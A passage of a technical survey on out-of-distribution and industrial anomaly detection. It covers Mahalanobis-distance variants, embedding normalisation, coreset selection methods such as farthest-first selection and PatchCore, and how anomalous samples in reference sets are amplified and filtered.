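Results from larger networks are broadly consistent with those of Ren and colleagues. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested transformers with ImageNet-1K as ID data. For a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k but not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the relative distance lowered average FPR95 from 53.2% to 39.8%. For the fine-tuned version, it raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 37.6%. The drawback of the subtraction may also be visible in a larger fine-tuned ViT. With the relative distance, its FPR95 fell from 32.2% to 27.2% on NINCO, a set of photographs chosen to show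 none of the ImageNet classes, but rose from 20.5% to 29.9% on Textures, whose images look much less like the training data.

### What normalisation repairs

The shared covariance matrix causes a different problem when embedding lengths differ between classes. Suppose class A's embeddings have a length of about 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction perpendicular to the class mean, while class B's have a length of about 20 and a standard deviation of 2. If both classes have the same number of images, the shared variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.6. An OOD input 3 units from A's mean is three of A's standard deviations away, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.9. An ordinary B image 4 units from B's mean is two of B's standard deviations away, but its Mahalanobis distance is 2.5, so the detector ranks it as more likely to be OOD than the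 actual OOD input.

Dividing every embedding by its length corrects the ranking. Both classes now have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The OOD input is about 0.3 from A's mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is roughly 3. The B image is 0.2 from B's mean, so its distance is roughly 2.

Mahalanobis++, compared with k-NN earlier, adds only normalisation to the Mahalanobis method. Müller and Hein normalise the training embeddings and each new embedding, without retraining the network.

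They also examined why some networks need normalisation. Gaussian embeddings with many dimensions should have nearly constant lengths within a class. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the lengths varied far more than in samples drawn from the fitted Gaussians. Its class variances also deviated from the shared variance, and a score of this deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12 after normalisation. In a ViT trained with the "augreg" procedure, the score was 0.05 before and after, so there was little to correct.

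In SwinV2-B, images with short embeddings scored as ID even when they were OOD. Müller and Hein found that artificially shortening the embeddings of OOD images made detection worse, and lengthening them made it better. This also explains why the Mahalanobis distance tends to accept plain-coloured images and other simple synthetic inputs, which activate the network weakly and so have short embeddings. Counting an FPR95 of at least 10% as a failure, the ordinary distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 synthetic tests on three networks, while the normalised distance failed none.

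On NINCO, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 of the 44 networks from 53.8% to 42.9%, and that of SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%. Average results over all five OOD datasets improved for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were augreg ViTs, as the variance measurements would suggest. Yang, Kim and Bahk found a similar benefit while testing their competing detector, CORE. Across five combinations of network and ID data, normalisation raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 74.5% to 83.6%.

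Combining normalisation with the relative distance does not improve detection over normalisation alone. In the tests of Müller and Hein, the relative distance with normalised embeddings had an average FPR95 of 38.9%, compared with 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. On NINCO, the two were practically equal. The evidence supports leaving out the global term when embeddings have unit length, unless including it improves results in tests on a particular network.

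### Why the same formula succeeds on one network and fails on another

Length is only one feature of how a network arranges its embeddings. Janiak and colleagues looked for a more general explanation in the geometry of the ID data. They write the squared distance as a product of two factors, which they call size and stretch. With δ for the difference between an embedding and the class mean, the product is

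‖δ‖² × Σᵢ (pᵢ/λᵢ),

where λᵢ is the variance in eigenvector direction i and pᵢ is the share of δ's squared length that lies in that direction. For the queries (3, 0) and (0, 3), size is 9 in both cases. Stretch is 1/9 for the first and 1/0.25 = 4 for the second, which again gives 1 and 36. An input can therefore receive a high squared distance because it is far from the mean or because it deviates in a direction where the training data hardly vary.

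The directions most useful for detection vary between networks. Janiak and colleagues found that some networks needed only a few high-variance directions to detect well, while the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k had most of its useful information in the low-variance directions. The 120 leading directions of Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network therefore don't indicate which directions are useful in another network.

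Two measurements of the training embeddings together predicted how well the detector worked:

- **Local intrinsic dimension.** This is the number of directions in which embeddings vary within a small neighbourhood. On a flat sheet, the number of neighbours within radius r grows as r², so the dimension is 2 even if each point has 768 coordinates. Janiak and colleagues estimate it from the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours.
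- **Within-class spectral slope.** They sort the variances λᵢ from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means that a few directions contain most of the variation within classes.

Networks with a smaller product of the dimension and the steepness of the slope tended to have a lower FPR95. This correlation does not show that lowering the product in a given network would improve detection.

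Janiak and colleagues then try to change the geometry without retraining. They divide each embedding by its length raised to a power β, so β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. At β = 0.5, an embedding of length 16 gets length 4. For each network, they compute the product for values of β between −2 and 2 and choose the β at the curve's most pronounced turning point, without using any OOD data. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five OOD datasets.

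| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet-1K | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| ViT CLIP, ImageNet-12k then ImageNet-1K | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| EVA02-L, ImageNet-22k then ImageNet-1K | 37.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 |
| Average of 21 networks | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |

The rule avoided the harm that full normalisation did to ViT-L, but did worse on EVA02-L than either fixed choice. On average, it improved on Mahalanobis++ by 0.4 points. Its theoretical basis is also incomplete, because a low product predicts success across networks, but within a single network the rule usually picks the β with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship across networks need not determine the one within a network.

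They connect the geometry to performance through the variance of the log score across ID images, since widely scattered ID scores are harder to separate from OOD scores. A formula fitted to the geometric measurements followed this variance only moderately well as β changed, with a median rank correlation of 0.54. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, point out that this variance is across different images scored against one reference set, so it does not measure how much a single image's score would change with another reference set.

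### Prototypes without a covariance matrix

A class mean is a kind of prototype, a single vector that represents a class. Contrastive training, as in SSD+, can make prototypes more representative because it pulls samples of the same class together. CIDER, another contrastive method that Müller and Hein describe, also spreads the classes apart on a sphere, though it uses k-NN for detection. Both methods require control over training, which developers often lack when they start from a public network.

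Yang, Kim and Bahk's method, CORE, computes prototypes after training and compares only directions. It removes the part of the embedding that lies along the classifier's weight vector for the predicted class, then takes the cosine similarity between the remainder and the average remainder of that class. Suppose the weight vector is (1, 0) and the average remainder points along (0, 1). The embeddings (3, 4) and (3, −4) produce the same logit for the class, but their remainders have cosine similarities of 1 and −1 with the average.

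About 13 training images per ImageNet class were enough to estimate these directions. CORE, which combines the cosine with the energy score, had an average AUROC of 84.9%, slightly above the 83.6% of the normalised Mahalanobis distance. Part of CORE's result comes from the energy score, so the 84.9% does not measure the value of the prototypes alone.

### What an average leaves out

A class mean can fall where there are no training samples. Suppose half the images of a class are centered at −4 along some direction and half at 4, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The class mean is 0 and the variance is 17. A query at 0 gets the best possible score, 0, even though it is four standard deviations from the center of each group, while a typical training image at 4 scores −16/17, or about −0.94. k-NN avoids this problem because it measures the distance to the nearest images in the groups.

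A Gaussian mixture, which gives each class several means, could represent the two groups. Müller and Hein note that such mixtures have worked on small datasets with changes to training, but that attempts to add them to existing ImageNet networks have failed. More flexible densities do not necessarily do better. Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians in their CIFAR-100 test with normalising flows, neural networks that can represent many shapes of distribution. Even with the global density subtracted, the flows had an AUROC of 78.3%, compared with 81.0% for the Gaussian version.

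Estimating the covariance matrix takes far more data than estimating the means, because the matrix contains 295,296 distinct numbers for embeddings with 768 entries. If a class has fewer samples than the embedding has entries, its own covariance matrix cannot be inverted, so the detector cannot compute the distance. Lee and Kang encountered this with skin-lesion images, where the rarest class had 80 reference samples and the embeddings had 768 entries. Sharing one matrix pools the samples of all classes, but it ignores differences in how widely each class is spread.

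When even the pooled data are scarce, developers can mix the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler matrix, a technique called shrinkage. A direction with an estimated variance of 0.0001 has a weight of 10,000 in the squared distance, so a small estimation error there can dominate the score. Mixing 99% of the estimated matrix with 1% of the identity matrix reduces that weight to about 99. Shrinkage does not address sampling error in the class means.

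Despite these losses, the method needs little storage and scores images quickly. For ImageNet-1K and 768-entry embeddings, the 1,000 means and the matrix take up about 5 megabytes, compared with more than 3 gigabytes for the full set of training embeddings. The detector can multiply each mean by a square root of Σ⁻¹ in advance and do the same to each new embedding. The ordinary Euclidean distances between the results are then the Mahalanobis distances. This takes about 1.4 million multiplications per image, compared with over 750 million for an exhaustive search through the training embeddings.

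Adding a class also takes little computation. Lee and colleagues compute the mean and covariance of the new class and average its covariance into the shared matrix with a weight of 1/(C + 1), where C is the number of existing classes. The network is not retrained, so this works only if its embeddings already separate the new class from the old ones.

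## Choosing which training samples to keep

Storing individual samples preserves details that class averages lose, but it can take a lot of memory and computation. ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images, and the ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues represents each one with 2,048 four-byte numbers. The full reference set takes up about 10 gigabytes, and comparing one new image with every stored sample takes about 2.6 billion multiplications. Detectors that store image patches have a similar problem with much smaller datasets, because one photograph can yield hundreds of embeddings.

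Developers therefore often keep only a subset of the training samples. A coreset is a subset chosen to represent the whole training set under a stated criterion, and that criterion determines which inputs the detector will accept.

### Random subsampling

The simplest method is to draw the subset at random. A random 1% of ImageNet is about 12,800 embeddings, or 105 megabytes. Sun and colleagues found that using this subset instead of the full training set raised the average FPR95 of their contrastively trained network only from 38.47% to 39.18%. Of the four OOD datasets, Textures had the largest change, from 15.55% to 16.97%. On the ordinary cross-entropy network, the average improved slightly, from 54.68% to 54.32%.

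They also reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The k-th distance is the radius of a ball around the query that contains a share k/n of the reference set, so k has to shrink with n to keep that share the same. If k stayed at 1,000, the ball would contain 7.8% of the sampled embeddings. That is equivalent to all the samples from 78 ImageNet classes, far too many to all resemble the query.

The small loss of accuracy suggests that most of the stored embeddings are redundant for this score. A ball that contains 1,000 embeddings from the full set will contain 10 from the 1% sample, give or take three. This 30% error in the count has little effect on the distance, because the number of neighbours grows steeply with the radius. If embeddings vary in 20 directions locally, the count grows as the 20th power of the radius, so a ball with a 1.3% larger radius contains 30% more neighbours.

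### Twenty samples for five million objects

Much smaller samples can work too. Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2013), in *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling*, drew 20 objects at random from a dataset and scored every object by its distance to the nearest of the 20. They compared this with an exhaustive search for each object's fifth-nearest neighbour on 16 datasets of 351 to 10 million objects. Random sampling had an average precision of 0.534, against 0.453 for the exhaustive search. On a dataset of 5.7 million records, sampling took about four seconds and the exhaustive search took 42 days.

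The difference in the averages comes largely from that one dataset, where the exhaustive search scored 0.002 and random sampling 0.933. Without it, the averages are 0.508 and 0.483. Still, random sampling was better on 11 of the 16 datasets and worse on only three.

Their explanation involves two probabilities. Let α be the share of objects that are far from a given outlier, and β the share of objects outside a given cluster of normal ones. With s samples, the outlier gets a high score if none of the samples is near it, which has probability α^s. All objects in the cluster get low scores if at least one sample comes from the cluster, which has probability 1 − β^s. The probability that the outlier scores higher than the whole cluster is at least

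α^s (1 − β^s).

For α = 0.99 and β = 0.5, this bound is 0.50 with one sample, 0.93 with six and 0.37 with a hundred. A large set of samples is likely to include other objects near the outlier, which makes the outlier look normal.

This advantage of small samples largely disappears in OOD detection if the reference set contains only ID data. The reference set must still include every kind of normal input. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally large, a random 1% of the images has only about a 0.3% chance of missing at least one class. But it has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing every image from an unusual group of 50.

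Leaving out such a group has little effect when k is 1,000, because 50 images are too few to make a query pass even when the detector stores the full training set. The effect is much larger when k is 1, since a single stored image from the group could have been enough to make the query pass.

Sugiyama and Borgwardt also found that drawing one sample and using it for every object worked better than drawing a new sample for each object. With separate samples, two objects can get different scores only because the detector compared them with different references.

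### Farthest-first selection

Farthest-first selection is designed to include unusual samples. It works as follows.

1. Keep any one sample.
2. For every other sample, compute the distance to the nearest kept sample.
3. Keep the sample for which this distance is largest.
4. Update the distances and repeat step 3 until the budget is used up.

The aim is a small covering radius, which is the largest distance from any training sample to its nearest kept sample. Finding the subset with the smallest possible covering radius is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Farthest-first selection approximates it, with a covering radius at most twice the smallest possible.

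To prove this, suppose the method keeps b samples and ends with a covering radius of R, so some sample p is at distance R from its nearest kept sample. Each sample the method added was at least R away from those already kept, since otherwise p would have been farther away and the method would have chosen it instead. The b kept samples and p are therefore b + 1 samples that are all at least R apart. For any other choice of b samples, two of these b + 1 must have the same nearest chosen sample. Because the two are at least R apart, at least one of them is R/2 or more from that chosen sample. No choice of b samples can therefore have a covering radius below R/2.

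Suppose the training samples are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the budget is two. The method starts with 0 and then keeps 10, the sample farthest from it. The covering radius is 3, the distance from the sample 3 to 0. Keeping 1 and 10 would give the best possible radius, 2, so the result is within the guarantee.

A random pair contains 10 with probability 2/5. If it doesn't, the covering radius is at least 7. A new normal input at 10.5 would then be at least 7.5 from the nearest kept sample, instead of 0.5, so the detector would probably flag it. Farthest-first selection keeps 10 no matter where it starts, but it would also keep 10 if that sample were a defective item included in the training data by mistake.

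Farthest-first selection can also leave ordinary inputs farther from the nearest reference than random selection would. With 0 and 10 as references, a new input at 2.5 is 2.5 from the nearest one. With the random pair 1 and 3, it would be only 0.5 away. Because farthest-first selection spreads its references over the whole range of the data, common kinds of input may get few of them.

Farthest-first selection also changes the meaning of the k-th distance. A random sample preserves the proportions of the training data, so the distance to the tenth neighbour still indicates how dense the data are around a query. Farthest-first selection evens out the density of the stored samples, so the k-th distance no longer properly measures the density of the training data. The method is better suited to detectors that use only the nearest stored sample.

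### PatchCore

PatchCore, a detector for industrial inspection, made farthest-first selection a standard choice for reference sets. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PatchCore, treats defect detection as an OOD problem in which only defect-free products are ID. The developer has photographs of good products but cannot list every possible defect in advance.

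PatchCore passes the photographs through a network trained on ImageNet and stores the middle-layer embeddings of small patches. Averaging each embedding with those of neighbouring patches makes it less sensitive to small shifts in position. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), 200 to 300 photographs of a typical product produce about 200,000 patch embeddings.

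Farthest-first selection then reduces this memory bank, often to 1% or 10% of its original size. For a new photograph, PatchCore finds the patch that is farthest from its nearest stored patch and bases the image's anomaly score on that distance. One scratched patch can therefore be enough to flag a product. PatchCore raises the score if the matching stored patch is isolated, so a patch that resembles a rare normal patch scores higher than one equally close to a common normal patch.

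On MVTec AD, a benchmark of 15 kinds of object and surface, Roth and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 99.6%. They found that the smaller memory bank reduced search time and retained performance. Random subsampling lost significant information, especially when it reduced the bank by several orders of magnitude. This can happen because a random subset may miss entire clusters that farthest-first selection covers, as their two-dimensional illustration shows. *Optimizing PatchCore for Few/many-shot Anomaly Detection* (2023) notes slight improvements from the reduction when there are many training images, but describes the effect with only a few images as largely unexplored.

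Selecting 2,000 of 200,000 patches takes about 400 million distance calculations, because the method compares every candidate with each newly kept patch. Roth and colleagues reduce the computation for each distance by randomly projecting the embeddings to fewer dimensions during selection. As *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) points out, the developer still has to collect all the candidates first, so building a small memory bank can still require a lot of memory.

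*CADIC* (Yang, Deng and Man, 2025) adapts the idea to a memory bank of fixed size that receives new data over time. The method finds the new embedding farthest from the bank and the two stored embeddings closest to each other. If the new embedding is farther from the bank than those two are from each other, it replaces one of them. For example, if the bank holds 0, 3 and 10, a new sample at 20 replaces 0 or 3, because it is 10 away from the bank and they are only 3 apart. A new sample at 12 is not added, because it is only 2 away. After processing the 15 MVTec categories in sequence, the shared memory bank had an average AUROC of 97.2%.

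Farthest-first selection is still used with newer networks. *StructCore* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to DINOv2 embeddings, keeping 1% of the patches by default and 10% in a robustness check.

### Medoids, clusters and density

Other criteria give more weight to common samples. Medoids are training samples chosen to minimise the total distance from every sample to its nearest medoid. K-means clustering minimises the total squared distance from samples to their cluster centres, which are averages and may not match any real sample. A developer can store either the centres or the samples closest to them.

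The difference becomes visible when the common values in the earlier example occur more often. Suppose there are ten images at each of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but still only one at 10. With a budget of two, the methods give these results:

| Method | What it minimises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Includes 10 with probability 2/41, about 5% |
| Farthest-first, starting at 0 | Largest distance to a kept sample (approximately) | 0 and 10 |
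| Medoids | Total distance to kept samples | 1 and 3, or 0 and 3 |
| K-means | Total squared distance to centres | Centres at 1.5 and 10 |

The medoids leave out the image at 10 because including it would raise the total distance from 27 to at least 40. K-means gives that image its own centre because it squares distances, which gives large ones more weight. With twenty images at each common value, the best K-means centres would instead be at 0.5 and about 2.7, and the image at 10 would no longer have its own. Farthest-first selection would keep the image at 10 however many common images there were.

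Sui, Lichau and colleagues (2026) combine coverage with density in *LIBAD*. They inspected battery electrodes, whose normal surfaces differ only subtly. Farthest-first selection kept too few examples of the most common textures, so normal electrodes with slight variations were relatively far from the nearest reference and caused false alarms.

Their method, DA-Core, chooses the candidate with the highest value of

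q = r · (1 + λρ),

where r is the distance to the nearest kept sample, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and ρ is the normalised local density. The constant λ controls the influence of density, and λ = 0 gives ordinary farthest-first selection. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the normalised density also ranges from 0 to 1. An isolated candidate with r = 1 and ρ = 0 gets a value of 1. A candidate in the densest region gets 1.19 if r = 0.7, so the method chooses it first, but only 0.85 if r = 0.5. Density can change the order of candidates at similar distances, but it cannot make the method ignore a very isolated sample.

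Sui and colleagues tested both methods on visible-light and X-ray images of the electrodes. They report FPR95 under the reversed convention, so it is a share of normal samples flagged:

| Share of patches kept | Farthest-first | DA-Core |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60.4% | 54.3% |
| 10% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 56.6% | – |

Of the bank sizes Sui and colleagues tried, 20% worked best for ordinary farthest-first selection, but DA-Core did better with a quarter of the memory. The improvement at 5% calls for some caution because results varied by four to six points (one standard deviation) across the ten random splits of the data, and AUROC rose only from 86.5% to 86.7%. They also chose λ = 0.7 using FPR95 on these same splits, which makes 54.3% somewhat optimistic. However, every other λ they tried between 0.3 and 1 also beat 60.4%.

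The benefit depended on the type of image. With visible-light images alone, DA-Core lowered FPR95 from 67.6% to 64.5%, but with low-resolution X-rays alone, FPR95 rose from 89.9% to 91.8%. Sui and colleagues suggest that density helps only when normal samples vary enough for the extra references to represent that variation. Their main comparison does not show whether a random sample, which also contains more references from dense regions, would have done as well.

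### Choosing whole images

All these methods need the embedding of every candidate before choosing which to keep. *LUMIN* (Yang, 2026) avoids this by choosing whole photographs based on 18 simple statistics, such as average colour, edge strength and contrast, so the detector computes embeddings only for the chosen photographs.

The first stage of the selection measures the distance, d, between each photograph's statistics and the average. It calculates a typicality score based on 1/(1 + d) and a diversity score proportional to d, rescales both to between 0 and 1, and averages them. For three photographs with d equal to 1, 3 and 9, the results are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.50. The highest scores therefore go to photographs very close to the average or very far from it. Because each photograph is scored separately, the selection can include two that are almost identical. Later stages refine the selection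 using more detailed visual features.

Yang compared the complete method with random selection and K-means on MVTec AD, using five random seeds. The table gives average precision for locating defective pixels, in percent:

| Photographs kept per category | LUMIN | Random | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.22 | 57.18 | 57.55 |
| 4 | 58.26 | 58.37 | 58.44 |
| 10 | 58.71 | 58.81 | 58.89 |
| 20 | 58.98 | 59.00 | 59.04 |

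None of the differences between selection methods was statistically significant. The number of photographs mattered more than the method, and most of the benefit came from the first photograph. Without reference photographs, Yang's detector reached 48.6% using its trained components alone. Farthest-first selection appears only in single-seed runs, where it scored about 58.5% with 20 photographs, in the same range as random selection.

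The methods differed much more in running time. Building memory banks of 20 photographs per category took 15 seconds with random selection. LUMIN also took 15 seconds, after a one-off 175 seconds to compute the statistics. Farthest-first selection took about 250 seconds using one average embedding per photograph, and about 1,440 seconds using all the patch embeddings.

These results do not necessarily contradict Roth and colleagues' finding that random subsampling loses information. They selected individual patches, so a random subset could miss an uncommon part of the product. Yang kept whole photographs, each contributing about a thousand patches. When every photograph shows the same object in nearly the same position, even one covers most of the object's parts.

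### When coverage matters

The random sample should be large enough to include the rarest normal variation that the detector should accept. If a variation makes up a share p of the training data, a random sample needs about 3/p items to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. That is about 300 items for a variation found in 1% of the data, and 30,000 for one found in 0.01%. A detector that requires k nearby items needs an even larger sample.

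With a budget well above this number, random selection is a sensible default. It takes almost no computation and preserves the density that k-NN relies on. The ImageNet results with 1% of the data fit this case, since that sample still contained about 13 images per class.

Farthest-first selection is more useful when the budget is below that number and the detector accepts an input based on a single close match. For example, it can keep a factory's detector from raising a false alarm every time a rare but acceptable surface finish appears. If most false alarms instead come from slight variations of common products, the results for battery electrodes suggest giving more weight to dense regions.

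Careful selection may not help even when the budget is very small. With one photograph per category, LUMIN's later stages improved average precision by 1.49 points on Real-IAD, a more varied benchmark of 30 products. This was the only significant difference in eight comparisons across two datasets, and a p-value of 0.037 could easily arise by chance in that many tests. The more reliable difference on MVTec AD was that random selection gave less consistent results with one photograph than with 20, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.20 and 0.02 points, respectively.

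## Anomalies that enter the reference set

Reference contamination is the presence of anomalous samples in the reference set. Suppose an inspection detector flags any patch whose distance to its nearest reference is more than 3, and scratches are typically at a distance of 8 from every normal patch. If the reference set includes one scratched patch by mistake, a similar scratch on a later product may be at a distance of only 1 from it, so the detector accepts the product. The detector still flags a dent that is at a distance of 8 from everything in the set, including the scratch.

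The harm therefore depends on whether later anomalies resemble the stored ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoftPatch*, mixed defective images into the MVTec AD training sets at a ratio of 10% and ran PatchCore on them. Compared with clean training data, average AUROC fell by less than a point, to 98.4%, when those images were removed from the test set, but it fell to 68.3% when they were left in. The second test is extreme because the memory bank can contain exact copies of the test patches. Rotating the training copies raised AUROC to 95.0%, but adding Gaussian noise to them raised it only to 76.0%. Jiang and colleagues argue that because MVTec's defects look very different from one another, the dataset hides a risk for factories where the same defect recurs.

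This risk is more evident with steel strip. In *When More References Hurt*, Kalantary and Khoramdel (2026) built a memory bank of 51,200 patches from eight defect-free photographs, then replaced some of the patches with defective ones. Replacing 256 patches (0.5%) reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, from 10.3% to 7.6%. Replacing 20% reduced it to 5.9%, so most of the drop came from the first 0.5%. This is probably because a few stored defects can resemble many later ones, but the result comes from a single experiment with one network.

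### How farthest-first selection collects anomalies

Farthest-first selection favours isolated samples, including defects. In *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) measured this effect on MVTec AD and on VisA, an inspection benchmark with 12 categories. They moved defective images from the test set into each training set until these made up about 5% of it, and did this three times with different images. Every selection method kept 1% of the candidate patches. The embeddings came from either WRN50, a convolutional network, or DINOv2.

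Because a defect usually covers only a small part of an image, far fewer than 5% of the patches were anomalous. In one MVTec test with WRN50, 12,586 of 2,996,448 candidate patches (0.42%) overlapped a defect. Farthest-first selection kept 29,958 patches, of which 2,065 (6.89%) were anomalous. Amplification is the share of anomalies in memory divided by their share in the candidate pool:

A = 6.89% / 0.42% = 16.4.

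An amplification of 1 means that the method neither favours nor avoids anomalies. Since the memory holds 1% of the candidates, a value of 16.4 also means that 16.4% of all anomalous patches entered it. For the same set of defective images, the methods had these amplifications:

| Selection method | MVTec, WRN50 | MVTec, DINOv2 | VisA, WRN50 | VisA, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densest patches | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
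| Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Medoids | 1.34 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| Farthest-first within each image | 2.73 | 2.60 | 2.55 | 3.42 |
| Farthest-first over all images | 16.41 | 23.83 | 31.17 | 43.57 |

Averaged over the three sets of defective images, the values in the last row range from 16.0 to 40.6. Normal patches from different photographs often resemble one another, so keeping one brings many others close to the memory. A defect that appears in only one photograph stays far from the memory until the method selects it. Selecting within each image limits this effect because every image has a fixed quota. Keeping only the densest patches avoids nearly all anomalies but also leaves out the rare normal patches that farthest-first selection is meant to preserve.

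A larger memory had lower amplification but contained more anomalies. At a budget of 10%, amplification was between 4.0 and 7.7, so 40% to 77% of all anomalous patches were in memory. Some anomalies must be stored for the memory to cover every candidate equally closely. At the 1% budget, Chae, Wang and Qin could prove that 0.6% to 6.3% of the stored anomalies were necessary for this, but they could not determine whether the rest were.

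### Filtering images that others cannot explain

Chae, Wang and Qin then developed CleanCon, a filter that removes suspicious images before farthest-first selection begins. It needs no labels and no separate clean data.

1. Draw 20 random groups, each with 20% of the training images, and store the patch embeddings of each group.
2. For each patch of an image, find the five nearest patches in every group that does not contain the image. Average these five, giving closer ones more weight, and measure the distance from the patch to the average.
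3. Take the median of these distances over the groups, and average the medians over the network's layers if it uses several.
4. Score the image by the mean of its highest 0.5% of patch values, which is about four patches out of 784.
5. Keep the half of the images with the lowest scores and select the memory from their patches. The memory has the same size as it would without the filter.

Step 2 excludes groups that contain the image because a scratch would otherwise match itself. The filter can still fail if several images have the same defect. Suppose 10 of 200 training images have the same scratch. For any one of them, about 87% of the groups in step 2 will contain at least one of the other nine, so the median distance could be small and the filter might keep the image.

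The table shows pixel average precision for locating defects, averaged over the three sets of defective images. The share of anomalies in memory is in brackets.

| Dataset and network | No filter | 50% of images kept | 80% of images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec, WRN50 | 57.7% (6.5%) | 61.1% (0%) | 62.1% (0.009%) |
| MVTec, DINOv2 | 69.3% (9.5%) | 72.6% (0%) | 73.1% (0.010%) |
| VisA, WRN50 | 39.3% (3.7%) | 39.7% (0.003%) | 40.6% (0.046%) |
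| VisA, DINOv2 | 47.3% (4.7%) | 51.6% (0.002%) | 53.9% (0.027%) |

Keeping 50% of the images improved average precision in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and set of defective images. Individual categories improved less consistently, in only 89 of 162 cases.

### Why the cleanest memory was not the most accurate

Keeping 80% of the images gave better results than keeping 50% in all 12 combinations, even though it left more anomalies in the memory in 11 of them. On VisA, average precision fell when the filter kept 90%.

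This does not show that stored anomalies are harmless, because even with 80% of the images kept, their share of the memory was about 80 to 900 times lower than without the filter. At such low levels, the choice of normal samples seems to matter more than removing the last few anomalies.

If only 5% of the training images are defective, a filter that discards half of the images must discard mostly normal ones, starting with the most unusual. The detector may then flag acceptable products that resemble the discarded normal images. In a test on six MVTec categories with defect-free training data, keeping only 50% of the images lowered average precision by 0.9 points.

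The number of normal images represented in memory does not explain the difference. When Chae, Wang and Qin increased the share of normal training images that contributed patches by 21 percentage points, average precision fell by 0.1 points. They suggest that which normal samples remain and how they are arranged in the embedding space may matter, but their experiments do not separate these factors. The result for VisA with WRN50 also depends on one category of circuit board. Without it, keeping 80% would have been 0.2 points worse than keeping 50%.

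### Filtering and reweighting patches

Most patches in a defective image are normal, so discarding the whole image wastes useful references. SoftPatch, from Jiang and colleagues, filters individual patches instead. It uses the local outlier factor to compare each patch with those at the same position in other training images, then removes the 15% with the highest values. Farthest-first selection then chooses references from the rest.

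Some defects may survive this filter, so SoftPatch also stores the outlier factor of each selected patch as a weight, w. A new patch's anomaly score is w times the distance to its nearest stored patch. If a stored scratch has a weight of 3 and a new scratch is 2 away from it, the new scratch scores 6 instead of 2, which exceeds the threshold of 3 in the first example. An exact copy of the stored scratch would still score 0 because its distance is 0.

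SoftPatch reached an AUROC of 98.2% in the test that had reduced PatchCore's to 68.3%. Almost all of the improvement came from the filter, which reached 98.4% without the weights. The weights made defect localization slightly more accurate in this test, but slightly less accurate when the test set did not contain the injected images. *SoftPatch+* (2024) keeps both filtering and reweighting.

Chae, Wang and Qin compared CleanCon with their own implementation of the SoftPatch rule, using one set of defective images per dataset and contamination level. CleanCon had higher pixel average precision in five of six comparisons. The exception was VisA with WRN50, where the SoftPatch rule reached 41.5% and CleanCon 40.1%, even though the SoftPatch memory contained about 18 times as many anomalies. The SoftPatch rule had a higher AUROC for whole images in all three comparisons with WRN50. The better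 filter therefore depends on the network and on whether the detector must locate defects or only flag defective products.

A few verified images can provide a more reliable starting point for filtering the rest. Kalantary and Khoramdel started with two verified photographs of steel and eight unverified ones, then rejected the 20% of unverified patches farthest from the verified ones. This removed 78% of the anomalous patches and 14% of the normal ones. In all five available comparisons on held-out data, filtering scored higher than adding every unverified patch, by an average of 1.4 points.

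Using the defect masks to remove every anomalous patch gave a slightly worse average than the imperfect filter (10.0% compared with 10.6%), so the cleanest memory was again not the most accurate. However, using eight verified photographs gave 14.1%, so checking images by hand is preferable when practical.

### Adding references during deployment

A detector can also add inputs to its reference set after deployment, which can help when the original set misses some kinds of normal input. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, when the detector flags a normal product, an inspector marks it as normal and the detector stores the product's patches that are least like the existing references. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari started with ten verified images per category and closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full training set. They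 simulated the inspector with correct labels, so the result does not account for human mistakes.

If no person checks which inputs the detector stores, it has to rely on its own decisions, and one error can lead to others. Suppose the references range from 0 to 10 and the detector accepts any input within 1 of a reference. It accepts an OOD input at 10.9 and stores it. It will then accept an input at 11.8, and if it stores that too, it will accept one at 12.7. With only the original references, it would have rejected the inputs at 11.8 and 12.7.

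Some methods try to keep anomalies out of the reference set by storing only inputs that the classifier labels confidently. *PROTON* (2026), a detector for medical images, requires a minimum probability for the predicted class. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) uses a similar rule for a model that adapts during deployment, but acknowledges that confidently mislabelled inputs can still enter the memory. Its method monitors the resulting drift, and a reset restores the original reference images.

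Another option is to store rejected inputs as examples of OOD data, which gives the detector some information about the OOD distribution. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with AdaODD, which starts as a k-NN detector with a weight of 1 for every training embedding. The score is the negative average of the distances to the k nearest references, with each distance multiplied by that reference's weight. Inputs with low enough scores enter the memory with a larger weight, such as 10, and those with high enough scores enter with a weight of 1.

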